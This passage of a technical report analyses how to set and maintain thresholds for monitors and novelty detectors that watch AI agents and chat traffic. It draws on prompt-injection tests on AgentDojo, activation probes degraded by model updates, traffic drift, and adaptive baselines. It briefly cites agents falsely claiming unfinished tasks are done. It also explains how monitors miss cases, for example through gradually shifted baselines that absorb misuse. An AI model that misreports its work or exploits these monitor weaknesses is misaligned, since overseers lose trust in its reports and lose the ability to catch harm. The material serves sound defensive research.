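Gao tested how well monitors with high AUROCs perform once someone sets a threshold. The monitors were probes trained on labelled examples, so their detection rates are not evidence about novelty detectors. But any score needs a threshold, and setting one is difficult for the same reasons.

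The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material an agent's tools return. The monitor scored the agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, just after it had received such material and before its next action. It had to predict whether the agent would carry out the hidden instructions. Gao ran each case ten times and treated the case as the alarm unit. A false alarm was a case in which the monitor flagged any safe attempt, and a detection was a case in which it flagged any unsafe one, so a case with both kinds of attempt could count as both. Gao set the thresholds on 100 other cases, using the 95% confidence rule above, and locked them before the test:

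| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms, 5% setting | Detected, 5% setting | False alarms, 10% setting | Detected, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.786 | 2 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Activations, last token | 0.803 | 0 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 14 of 75 | 20 of 38 |
| Text and last token | 0.799 | 0 of 75 | 1 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Activations, averaged | 0.922 | 0 of 75 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 |

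The monitor with the highest AUROC, 0.922, detected none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% setting. (Its AUROC compares single attempts while the others compare whole cases, so the four aren't strictly comparable.) The other three monitors had thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 10%, but their actual rates were 18.7% to 20.0%. For the last-token probe, Gao calculates that a result this bad had a probability of about 0.17% if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The distributions evidently differed, even though the cases came from the same benchmark and the same agent. Changing user traffic can also push false alarms above the intended limit.

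Gao decided in advance that the test needed at least 40 positive cases. It had 38, so Gao labeled the result "support-insufficient". The shortfall makes the detection rates less certain but does not affect the excess false alarms, which Gao counted among the 75 negative cases.

The choice of unit changed the results considerably. At the 5% setting, the text monitor caught 2 of 38 positive cases when the unit was ten attempts, and 5 of 14 when Gao used only the first attempt at each case and reset the thresholds. Neither figure can be inferred from the other, so an operator whose agent tries each task once can't rely on a test that allowed ten tries.

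A second benchmark, which used business software in a browser, had too few independent units for calibration. Its test produced 2,237 scored steps, but these came from only a few dozen task templates. Gao had 23 templates with safe runs for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed for even a 10% limit. The monitors therefore had no valid threshold and raised no alarms. Gao reports this as an abstention because a false-alarm rate of zero would look like a success.

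Activations clearly helped in two other tasks, recognising high-stakes requests and predicting whether a Llama model would refuse a request. At the 5% setting, adding activations to a text monitor raised the detection rate from 38% to 64% on the first task and from 61% to 72% on the second, with actual false-alarm rates below 3%. The gains were smaller at the 10% setting, and the gain for high-stakes requests could have been due to chance. Neither monitor reached the 80% detection rate that Gao required at both settings.

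Gao also retrained the refusal monitor to focus on low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its detection rate rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. Choosing between the two versions by AUROC would have selected the less useful one, although this was an exploratory test on data Gao had already examined, and a similar attempt at 5% failed.

### Combining detectors over a whole unit

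A combination of novelty detectors needs only one threshold, but the held-out normal data used to set it must consist of whole alarm units. The engineer combines the detectors' scores at each check, finds the highest combined score in each unit, and uses these maximum scores to set the threshold.

Combining the detectors on each message before taking the conversation's highest score matters most for an AND rule, which requires both detectors to flag. Suppose two independent detectors each flag 1% of normal messages. Both flag the same message with probability 0.01%, so an AND rule applied to each message would flag about 0.5% of normal 50-message conversations. If the engineer instead applies the rule to whole conversations, the two flags may come from different messages, such as the third and the fortieth. Each detector flags 39.5% of normal conversations, and both flag 15.6%.

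Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tested an AND rule over whole units, in their case a robot's complete attempt at a task. One detector measures how unfamiliar the camera images look to the robot's control model. The other measures how widely the model's proposed movements disagree. Römer and colleagues fitted and calibrated both using only successful attempts. They set thresholds either for whole attempts or for each moment separately, aiming for false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%:

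| Threshold | AND: false alarms | AND: failures caught | OR: false alarms | OR: failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole attempt, constant | 13% | 59% | 57% | 93% |
| Whole attempt, varying over time | 16% | 72% | 82% | 98% |
| Each moment separately | 35% | 91% | 95% | 100% |

Calibrating each moment separately more than doubled the AND rule's false alarms, though it also caught more failures. Even the whole-attempt thresholds produced more false alarms than their targets allowed. One likely reason is that many successful test attempts took place under conditions absent from calibration, such as blocks of a different size. The calibration sets were also small, with 50 attempts for each simulated task and 10 for each real one.

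Römer and colleagues calibrated each detector separately and then raised an alarm only if both detectors fired. In familiar conditions, this keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit, but usually so far below it that the system misses anomalies it could have caught. An engineer could instead take the lower of the two standardised scores at each moment and calibrate a single threshold on the highest of these values over each attempt.

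### What each response can bear

The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what happens after an alarm. Schirmer and colleagues mention stopping the model, calling a stronger checking model, and asking a person to review the case as possible responses. An operator can also just log the alarm. There seem to be no published figures for the rates that operators of language models accept, so the rates in the following budget are invented.

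*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) shows where to start, using an industrial plant. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a 0.1% false-alarm rate means about three false alarms a day and a 1% rate about 29. For an assistant, suppose the million requests a day of the earlier example arrive in 100,000 conversations. Reviewers can read 100 flagged conversations a day, which at ten minutes each is about 17 hours of work. If nearly all alarms are false, the monitor can flag at most 0.1% of normal conversations:

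| Response | Tolerable rate per conversation | False alarms a day | Main cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 5% | 5,000 | storage and some loss of privacy |
| Automatic second check | 1% | 1,000 | computing time |
| Human review | 0.1% | 100 | ten minutes of work |
| Block | 0.01% | 10 | a user loses legitimate help |

If each conversation has ten messages and errors are independent, the review budget allows a false alarm rate of only about 0.01% per message. An engineer who calibrated the detector to 0.1% per message would send reviewers about 1,000 conversations a day instead of 100.

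Adding a second check allows a looser threshold on the novelty detectors. If the detectors flag 1% of 100,000 normal conversations a day and the second check dismisses 90% of those, 100 a day reach the reviewers. The engineer must measure that 90% on normal conversations the detectors have flagged, because these are unusual and may be harder to dismiss than ordinary ones. If the detectors catch 60% of real cases and the second check passes on 90% of those, the reviewers see 54% of real cases. The second check is worthwhile only if the detectors alone would catch less than 54% with a threshold that flags 0.1% of normal conversations.

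The second check can be a small model. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't. With the same amount of human review, simple classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many of these cases as the best language model acting as a judge, but the classifiers needed labelled examples.

When there are too many alarms to review, reading only those with the highest scores may not help much. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that true and false alarms from widely used agent monitors often had similar scores, and that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms concerned safe behaviour. The false share would be higher in ordinary traffic, where unsafe behaviour is presumably much rarer than in such tests.

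Blocking also requires the alarm to arrive in time. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) took three detectors designed for computer logs and tested them on agents' tasks, with thresholds meant to flag 10% of successful runs. One detector caught most of the failed runs on three of the four benchmarks, but all three detectors raised their alarms shortly before the run ended. By then the agent may already have done the damage, though the alarms may still be useful for review.

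When false alarms block conversations, the rate per user may matter more than the rate per conversation. If 0.1% of conversations are wrongly blocked and the errors are independent, someone who has one conversation a day has a 31% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once in a year. At 0.01%, the chance is 3.6%. In practice the errors would probably cluster, so most users would never be wrongly blocked, while a few with unusual requests would be blocked repeatedly. Gao found a similar concentration on AgentDojo. At the 5% setting, the text monitor raised two false alarms, both on tasks in the workplace chat program Slack. Its false-alarm rate was 14% on those tasks and 2.7% overall.

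## What happens when normal user traffic keeps changing?

The false-alarm guarantees depend on exchangeability, which fails when the distribution of traffic changes over time (statisticians call such traffic non-stationary). Gao's monitors exceeded a 10% false-alarm limit even within one benchmark, and a public service has much less control over the traffic it receives.

### Why normal traffic changes

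Normal traffic changes as new users arrive with their own languages and topics, and as existing users find new uses for the service. It also varies with the time of day, since students may ask for homework help in the evening and office workers may write emails in the morning. A product launch can change traffic within hours. The operator may also update the watched model, which changes its activations even if users keep sending the same requests.

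The cause of a change matters because engineers can prepare for some changes in advance. They know the time of day and the date of a launch or update, so they can have a new baseline ready, but they get no notice before a new group of users arrives.

In *CAShift*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared how different changes to cloud software affect its logs. They recorded system calls, the requests that programs make to an operating system, while changing the application, its version or the container runtime, the software layer that runs the application. Changing the application or version altered the frequency of some calls by more than three percentage points. The largest difference between attacks and normal operation was 4.7 points. Changing the runtime altered some frequencies by more than 30 points, so by this measure a harmless infrastructure change appeared much more unusual than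 an attack.

Most of the detectors tested had learned only from normal logs. When normal traffic changed, the F1-score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, fell by 17% on average and by up to 34%.

### How people's use of AI assistants has changed

For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, a total of 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings or reflections grew from a few percent to roughly a fifth in every country.

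Existing users contributed to this change too. The researchers compared the first and last three active months of 449 people, typically 20 months apart. The expressive share rose by 13.7 percentage points within users, and it rose for 81% of them. The two kinds of conversation also differed in language. In India, 89% of conversations that requested a task were in English, compared with 69% of expressive ones, mainly because the two kinds covered different topics. The participants did paid online work and volunteered their histories, so other users may have changed by a different amount.

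*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) found almost the opposite pattern in older data from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, covering April to September 2024. Simple factual questions fell from 62% to 49% of tasks and text generation rose from 6% to 12%, but individual users hardly changed their habits. Most of the trend came from later users, who behaved differently from earlier ones. The two studies cover different products, and six months may be too short for habits to change much.

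The difference matters when deciding whether to give each user a separate baseline. If most change comes from new users, existing users' baselines should stay accurate, but each new user starts without one. If existing users start behaving differently, their own baselines go out of date too.

The average number of user messages per Copilot conversation also rose about 1.5-fold in those six months. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1% per message and errors are independent, going from ten messages to fifteen raises the chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation from 1.0% to 1.5%, even if the messages are no more unusual than before.

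Some of the change comes from software rather than people. In WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, Hicke and Tomlinson found large spikes of prompts that repeated the same template for jobs such as translation, which suggests that software sent them. They excluded the most affected period, from September 2024 onwards. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) also uses WildChat and reports growth in conversational and personal topics, but automated prompts may have distorted that trend.

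The effects of product launches are harder to isolate. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that the range of topics per user grew steadily and rose markedly after OpenAI released GPT-4o. The timing suggests that the launch contributed, but other things may have changed at the same time.

These studies show that normal use changes considerably, but none of them ran a novelty detector, so they don't show how many false alarms the change would cause.

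### When the watched model changes

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained monitors on the activations of two open models, updated the models, and applied the old monitors to the new activations. The results show how far routine updates can move the activations that both these monitors and novelty detectors use. They aren't evidence about novelty detectors themselves, because the monitors were supervised linear probes.

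The updates were of two main types. Quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Fine-tuning trains the model further, here with LoRA, which learns a small set of added weights. Engineers can load these weights separately or merge them into the model. QLoRA applies the same method to a quantized model. The study covered 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and training sample:

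| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes losing at least 0.05 | Probes falling below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, loaded separately | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The damage also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests the model should refuse. Some of the fine-tuning specifically changed how the models handled personal information, which may partly explain the 57%.

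The updates had mostly moved the relevant information without destroying it. In a smaller test, new probes trained on the updated activations typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. Another repair needed no labels. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a mapping from the new activations to the old ones, and gave the mapped activations to the old probe. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, with success defined as recovering half the lost AUROC or getting back above 0.70.

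AUROC can miss a rise in false alarms. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but more normal items cross the old threshold. Duan also reports detection rates at fixed false-alarm rates, which don't measure how many false alarms the old threshold would produce either.

A novelty detector may be more sensitive than a probe, because a probe measures one direction in the activations while a Mahalanobis distance adds up changes in all directions. Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations that follow a Gaussian, and an update shifts the average by a tenth of a standard deviation in every independent direction. This raises a 1% false-alarm rate to about 3%, and a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation raises it to about 30%.

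Before releasing a model update, the engineer can run stored normal requests through the new model and refit the detector and threshold. This takes computing time and requires the operator to keep users' texts. Duan's mapping might avoid the refit, but a mapping fitted to ordinary prompts could misplace unusual ones, and Duan didn't test it with novelty detectors.

### What a small shift does to a combination

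Suppose normal scores follow a standard bell curve and a threshold of 2.33 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. If every normal score then rises by half a standard deviation, the rate becomes 3.4%. Alternatively, suppose existing users don't change, but a new group with scores two standard deviations higher makes up 10% of the traffic. The detector flags 37% of the new group's requests, and the overall false-alarm rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 37%, or 4.6%.

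Three such detectors with independent errors, two of which must agree, start from a much lower rate. The last column applies the combined rate to 100,000 normal conversations a day, treating each conversation as one item:

| Normal traffic | One detector | Two of three | False alarms a day, two of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.0% | 0.030% | 30 |
| All scores up by half a standard deviation | 3.4% | 0.34% | 340 |
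| New group of 10%, shifted by two | 4.6% | 3.2% | 3,150 |

The half-unit shift raises each detector's false-alarm rate 3.4-fold and the combination's rate elevenfold. The combination raises a false alarm only when two detectors err at once, so its rate grows roughly with the square of the individual rate. It still raises fewer false alarms than any one of its detectors. But a single detector with a threshold strict enough to match the combination's initial rate of 0.030% would reach only 0.17% after the shift, half the combination's rate.

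The new group does far more damage because it triggers all three detectors, which makes their errors dependent. The errors are still independent among existing users and within the new group, but in the mixed traffic, an alarm from one detector suggests that the request came from the new group, which makes alarms from the others more likely. The correlation between their alarms rises from 0 to 0.27. If the errors had stayed independent at 4.6% per detector, the combined error rate would have been 0.6% instead of 3.2%.

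Each detector's false alarms rise less than fivefold, but the combination's rise about a hundredfold, so an engineer who monitors each detector separately could badly underestimate the problem.

### Letting the baseline follow the traffic

Rolling retraining regularly refits the detectors on recent traffic, for example every night on the last 30 days. This handles slow changes well but always lags behind sudden ones. If a launch brings in a new group that makes up 10% of requests, the group still accounts for only 1% of the training data after three days. The training data also loses seasonal requests once they are more than 30 days old, and each refit needs a new calibration set.

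An adaptive threshold changes the cutoff without changing the detectors. A simple version flags any request that scores higher than 99% of recent ones. This keeps the share of requests flagged roughly constant, which suits reviewers with limited time, but the false-alarm rate can still vary. If 5% of requests were attacks one day, the detector would still flag only 1% of requests and miss at least four fifths of the attacks.

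Raising the threshold also makes the detector miss more anomalies. In the example with the new group, the threshold has to rise from 2.33 to 3.31 to bring the total share of harmless requests flagged back to 1%. If anomalies' scores average four standard deviations above those of existing users, the detector catches 95% of them at the original threshold and 76% at the new one. The change also affects users unequally, since the detector still flags 9.6% of the new group's harmless requests but only 0.05% of everyone else's.

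Weighted conformal p-values correct for a known change in the mix of traffic. Each calibration item gets a weight w, which is how much more common such normal items are now than they were at calibration. The p-value for a new item x with score s is then

p = (w(x) + sum of w over calibration items scoring at least s) / (w(x) + sum of w over all calibration items)

With all weights equal to 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. Suppose the calibration set holds 900 requests in English and 100 in Portuguese, but Portuguese now makes up 40% of normal traffic. English requests get a weight of 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, and Portuguese requests get 0.4/0.1, or 4. A new Portuguese request scores below two of the English calibration requests and eight of the Portuguese ones. Its ordinary p-value is 11/1,001, or 0.011. Its weighted p-value is (4 + 1.33 + 32)/1,004, or 0.037, so the request looks less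 unusual.

Weighting makes the threshold less precise, because a few heavily weighted items now count for most of the result. By a common rule of thumb, the 1,000 weighted items give about as much precision as 500 equally weighted ones. The method also can't help with a language that is missing from the calibration set, because there are no items in that language to weight more heavily. The weights are easy to calculate for two languages but hard to estimate for texts that differ in many ways. An engineer who estimates them from unlabelled traffic may also give extra weight to calibration items that resemble a growing kind of misuse.

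### Separate detectors for kinds of traffic and periods of time

Giving each kind of traffic its own detector and threshold avoids the unfairness of a single cutoff. In the example, both groups would have a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the threshold for existing users could stay at 2.33. Different products may need separate baselines from the start. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) found that just over 2% of prompts to Microsoft's workplace assistant were for informal exchange or entertainment, so a burst of casual chat would be much more unusual there than on a general-purpose chatbot.

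Time of day can also define a kind of traffic. Suppose scores for normal traffic are half a standard deviation above average at night and half a standard deviation below it during the day, with equal traffic in both periods. A single threshold that flags 1% of requests overall would flag 1.9% at night and 0.1% during the day. A separate threshold for each period would flag 1% in both.

Every additional detector needs its own normal data. Keeping the false-alarm rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence takes 2,995 independent normal conversations for each kind of traffic. Collecting that many in a language with 50 conversations a day would take two months, and the way people use the language may change again in that time. Someone could also disguise a harmful request as fiction, or as another kind of traffic that normally varies a lot.

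Netdata, a tool that monitors computer metrics such as processor load, raises an alarm only when detectors trained at different times all flag an anomaly. As Maguire explains in *Extending Netdata's anomaly detection training window*, it originally trained a k-means detector for each metric on only the last four hours, so a harmless job that ran a few times a day could look anomalous. Keeping the old detectors lets the system use patterns from a longer period without extra training. The older detectors run only when the newest one flags an anomaly.

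Maguire proposed training a new detector every three hours on six hours of data and keeping the latest nine, which together cover roughly the last day. Of two computers with the same workload, the one using these settings had a consistently lower anomaly rate. When the developers triggered a real anomaly, the rate rose on both, but stayed a little lower with the new settings. Maguire doesn't report a false-alarm rate, and one comparison can't show how many real faults these settings would miss.

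One detector that has learned a fault as normal can also prevent an alarm even when all the others flag that fault. With nine detectors and a new one every three hours, each remains in use for 27 hours, so a fault that went unnoticed on Monday morning could recur that evening without raising an alarm.

### Testing for change and asking people

Instead of updating on a schedule, the engineer can test whether the whole stream of scores has changed. Comparing two large samples can reveal a small shift that no single request would show. With millions of requests, though, the test will also detect differences too small to matter. Yet a small change in the distribution can still be important. A group that makes up 1% of traffic and always triggers an alarm would roughly double a 1% false-alarm rate, while the scores for the other 99% of traffic stayed the same. As with batch scoring, ten harmful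 requests in a million would have almost no effect on the result.

A test also can't distinguish a wave of new customers from a wave of attacks, so someone has to look at the new items. In *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (2023), Han, Wang and colleagues built a system called OWAD that combines a change test with human review. It works with neural networks that have learned only from normal data:

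1. Convert each output into its rank among outputs for normal data, so that it has a clear probabilistic meaning.
2. Compare histograms of the old and new ranks. A permutation test shuffles the two samples together many times and checks how often a random split produces as large a difference.
3. If the distribution has changed, select old items that still represent normal use, plus as few new items as possible, so that together they reproduce the new distribution. Analysts examine the selected new items and remove any anomalies.
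4. Retrain the network on the selected items, while discouraging changes to the weights that matter most for the old items that are still valid.

The last step minimises

L(θ*) + λ Σ Ωᵢ (θᵢ* − θᵢ)²

where L is the network's usual training error, θᵢ and θᵢ* are the old and new values of weight i, Ωᵢ measures how important that weight is for the old items still in use, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network can then learn new behaviour without forgetting everything it knew, and it is free to forget behaviour that has disappeared.

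Han and colleagues tested OWAD on network traffic, supercomputer logs and login records. For the logs, they adapted the detector once, with labels for at most 30% of the new data, and then tested it in three successive periods:

| Method | False alarms in periods 1, 2 and 3 | Anomalies missed in periods 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 2,404 / 903 / 6,585 | 135 / 34 / 39 |
| Retraining on old and new data | 2,238 / 933 / 6,213 | 233 / 32 / 28 |
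| OWAD | 1,491 / 701 / 2,519 | 120 / 34 / 35 |

OWAD was the only method tested on these logs that reduced false alarms without missing more anomalies in any period. Its advantage came largely from how well it chose which items to label. When analysts labelled nearly all the new data, some of the simpler methods did better.

The researchers also tried the system for 18 weeks on the control network of a Chinese electricity company. These are the numbers of false alarms on three devices:

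| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, without adaptation | Week 18, adapted in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | not adapted |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

On device B, the number of users and the use of a file-transfer service had changed dramatically. On device C, a system update had changed the order in which services started. Reviewing about 200 log entries for one device took an operator half an hour.

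This is unusually direct evidence of how many false alarms a fixed baseline can cause and how many a single update can prevent. But Han and colleagues didn't know which real anomalies had occurred, so the field test can't show whether the adapted detectors would still have caught them. The change test also found no shift on device A, although its false alarms had risen more than fivefold by week 18. Unless the device was just writing more logs by then, the test may have missed a change among the highest scores.

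Later systems try to reduce the human work. *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi, 2025) lets the detector label new data itself and reports F1-scores up to 11.7% better than OWAD's. This detector learns from labelled attacks as well as normal traffic, so the result doesn't show that novelty detectors can work without human reviewers. *ACORN-IDS* (2026) is closer to novelty detection because it needs no labelled attacks. It keeps adapting to an unlabelled stream of network traffic and reportedly outperforms earlier novelty detectors. Both systems avoid manual labelling, but this means that no person judges whether new behaviour is harmless.

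Reviewers can also help reset a threshold by checking the few highest-scoring conversations in the calibration set. If one conversation in 10,000 is a real case, 2,995 recent conversations have about a 26% chance of containing at least one. A real case with the highest score would set the threshold far too high. Reviewers don't need to read the rest of the set, because low-scoring conversations don't affect the threshold.

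However, reviewers who see only flagged conversations can tell the engineer when the threshold is too low, but not when it is too high, because they never see the cases it misses. Their corrections therefore tend to raise the threshold. Adding a random sample of unflagged conversations hardly helps because missed cases are so rare that a sample of 1,000 would contain one only about a tenth of the time.

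### What an adapting baseline can absorb

Any baseline that learns from new traffic can also learn from faults and misuse. Consider the imaginary machine, whose temperature averages 60 degrees with a standard deviation of 2. A detector flags readings more than 4.7 degrees above the baseline average, which gives 1% false alarms. Each evening, it moves that average halfway towards the day's actual average. Suppose a fault then makes the machine 0.2 degrees hotter every day. The gap between the machine and the baseline soon settles at 0.4 degrees, which raises the alarm rate to only 1.7%. The rate is still 1.7% after 100 days, when the machine averages 80 degrees. With a fixed baseline, the detector would have been flagging half of the readings by about day 23.

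Misuse of a shared service is usually too rare to move a baseline this way. Ten harmful requests in a million hardly change the mean and covariance of a Gaussian. Detectors based on close neighbours are more vulnerable, because a user who sends a few dozen near-identical requests may make the next one look ordinary. A personal baseline is more vulnerable still, since it contains only the user's own requests. Someone who moves gradually from chemistry homework to dangerous synthesis could shift their baseline enough that the synthesis requests look normal.

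As a precaution, the detector can learn only from items that didn't raise an alarm, but this excludes many requests from legitimate new users, who are the reason for adapting, and includes all the misuse that the detector missed. Human review before each update is safer, though a reviewer who sees one small change at a time may approve every change. Han and colleagues leave attacks on OWAD itself and the effect of wrong labels to future work.

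A fixed baseline never adds new traffic to what counts as normal, but it soon becomes impractical. On device C, it would have produced more than 3,000 false alarms instead of 98. If reviewers then ignore alarms or raise the threshold, the service still loses detections.

### Keeping a fixed reference beside an adaptive baseline

A natural reply to this dilemma is to use both. The engineer keeps one detector fitted to an old, carefully checked set of normal data, and runs an adaptive one beside it. The two can agree or disagree in four ways:

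| Fixed reference | Adaptive detector | Harmless explanation | Harmful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | a new kind of request | a new kind of misuse |
| Alarm | No alarm | a use that has become common | misuse that the baseline has absorbed |
| No alarm | Alarm | an old or seasonal use has returned | misuse in a familiar form that has become rare |
| No alarm | No alarm | ordinary use | misuse that resembles ordinary use |

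The second row is the reason for keeping the reference. In the example of the overheating machine, the reference would raise more and more alarms while the adaptive detector raised almost none, and the growing difference would reveal the drift. But a harmless change of the same size would produce the same difference, so disagreement shows that behaviour has become familiar since the reference was made, not whether it is acceptable. An item that both detectors rate as normal could still be misuse, because the reference may contain misuse that nobody noticed.

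No fixed fusion rule solves this problem. If an alarm requires both detectors, the system can still miss a fault that the adaptive detector has learned to treat as normal, even when the reference detector flags it. If either detector is enough, the reference detector's false alarms return. After the half-unit shift, it would flag 3,400 of 100,000 normal conversations a day, and reviewers can read only 100.

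The disagreements are more useful as a sign that a person should examine a whole kind of traffic. The engineer could group the conversations that only the reference flags, and have reviewers read five from each of 20 groups. The reviewers might recognise one group as customers from a new country and approve adding it to the reference. The reference would then change only after someone had checked each addition. The engineer should also keep a copy of the original reference, so that reviewers can see how much it has changed after many small approvals.

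Grouping works well for a fault that affects every reading, or for misuse that forms its own group, but badly when misuse is grouped with similar harmless requests. If 1% of the conversations in a group are harmful, a reviewer who samples five has only about a 5% chance of seeing a harmful one, and could approve the misuse along with the rest of the group.

For an activation detector, the engineer has to rerun the reference requests through each updated model. The updated model may reply differently to the same requests, so if the detector uses activations from the replies, someone has to check that the new replies are still examples of normal behaviour.
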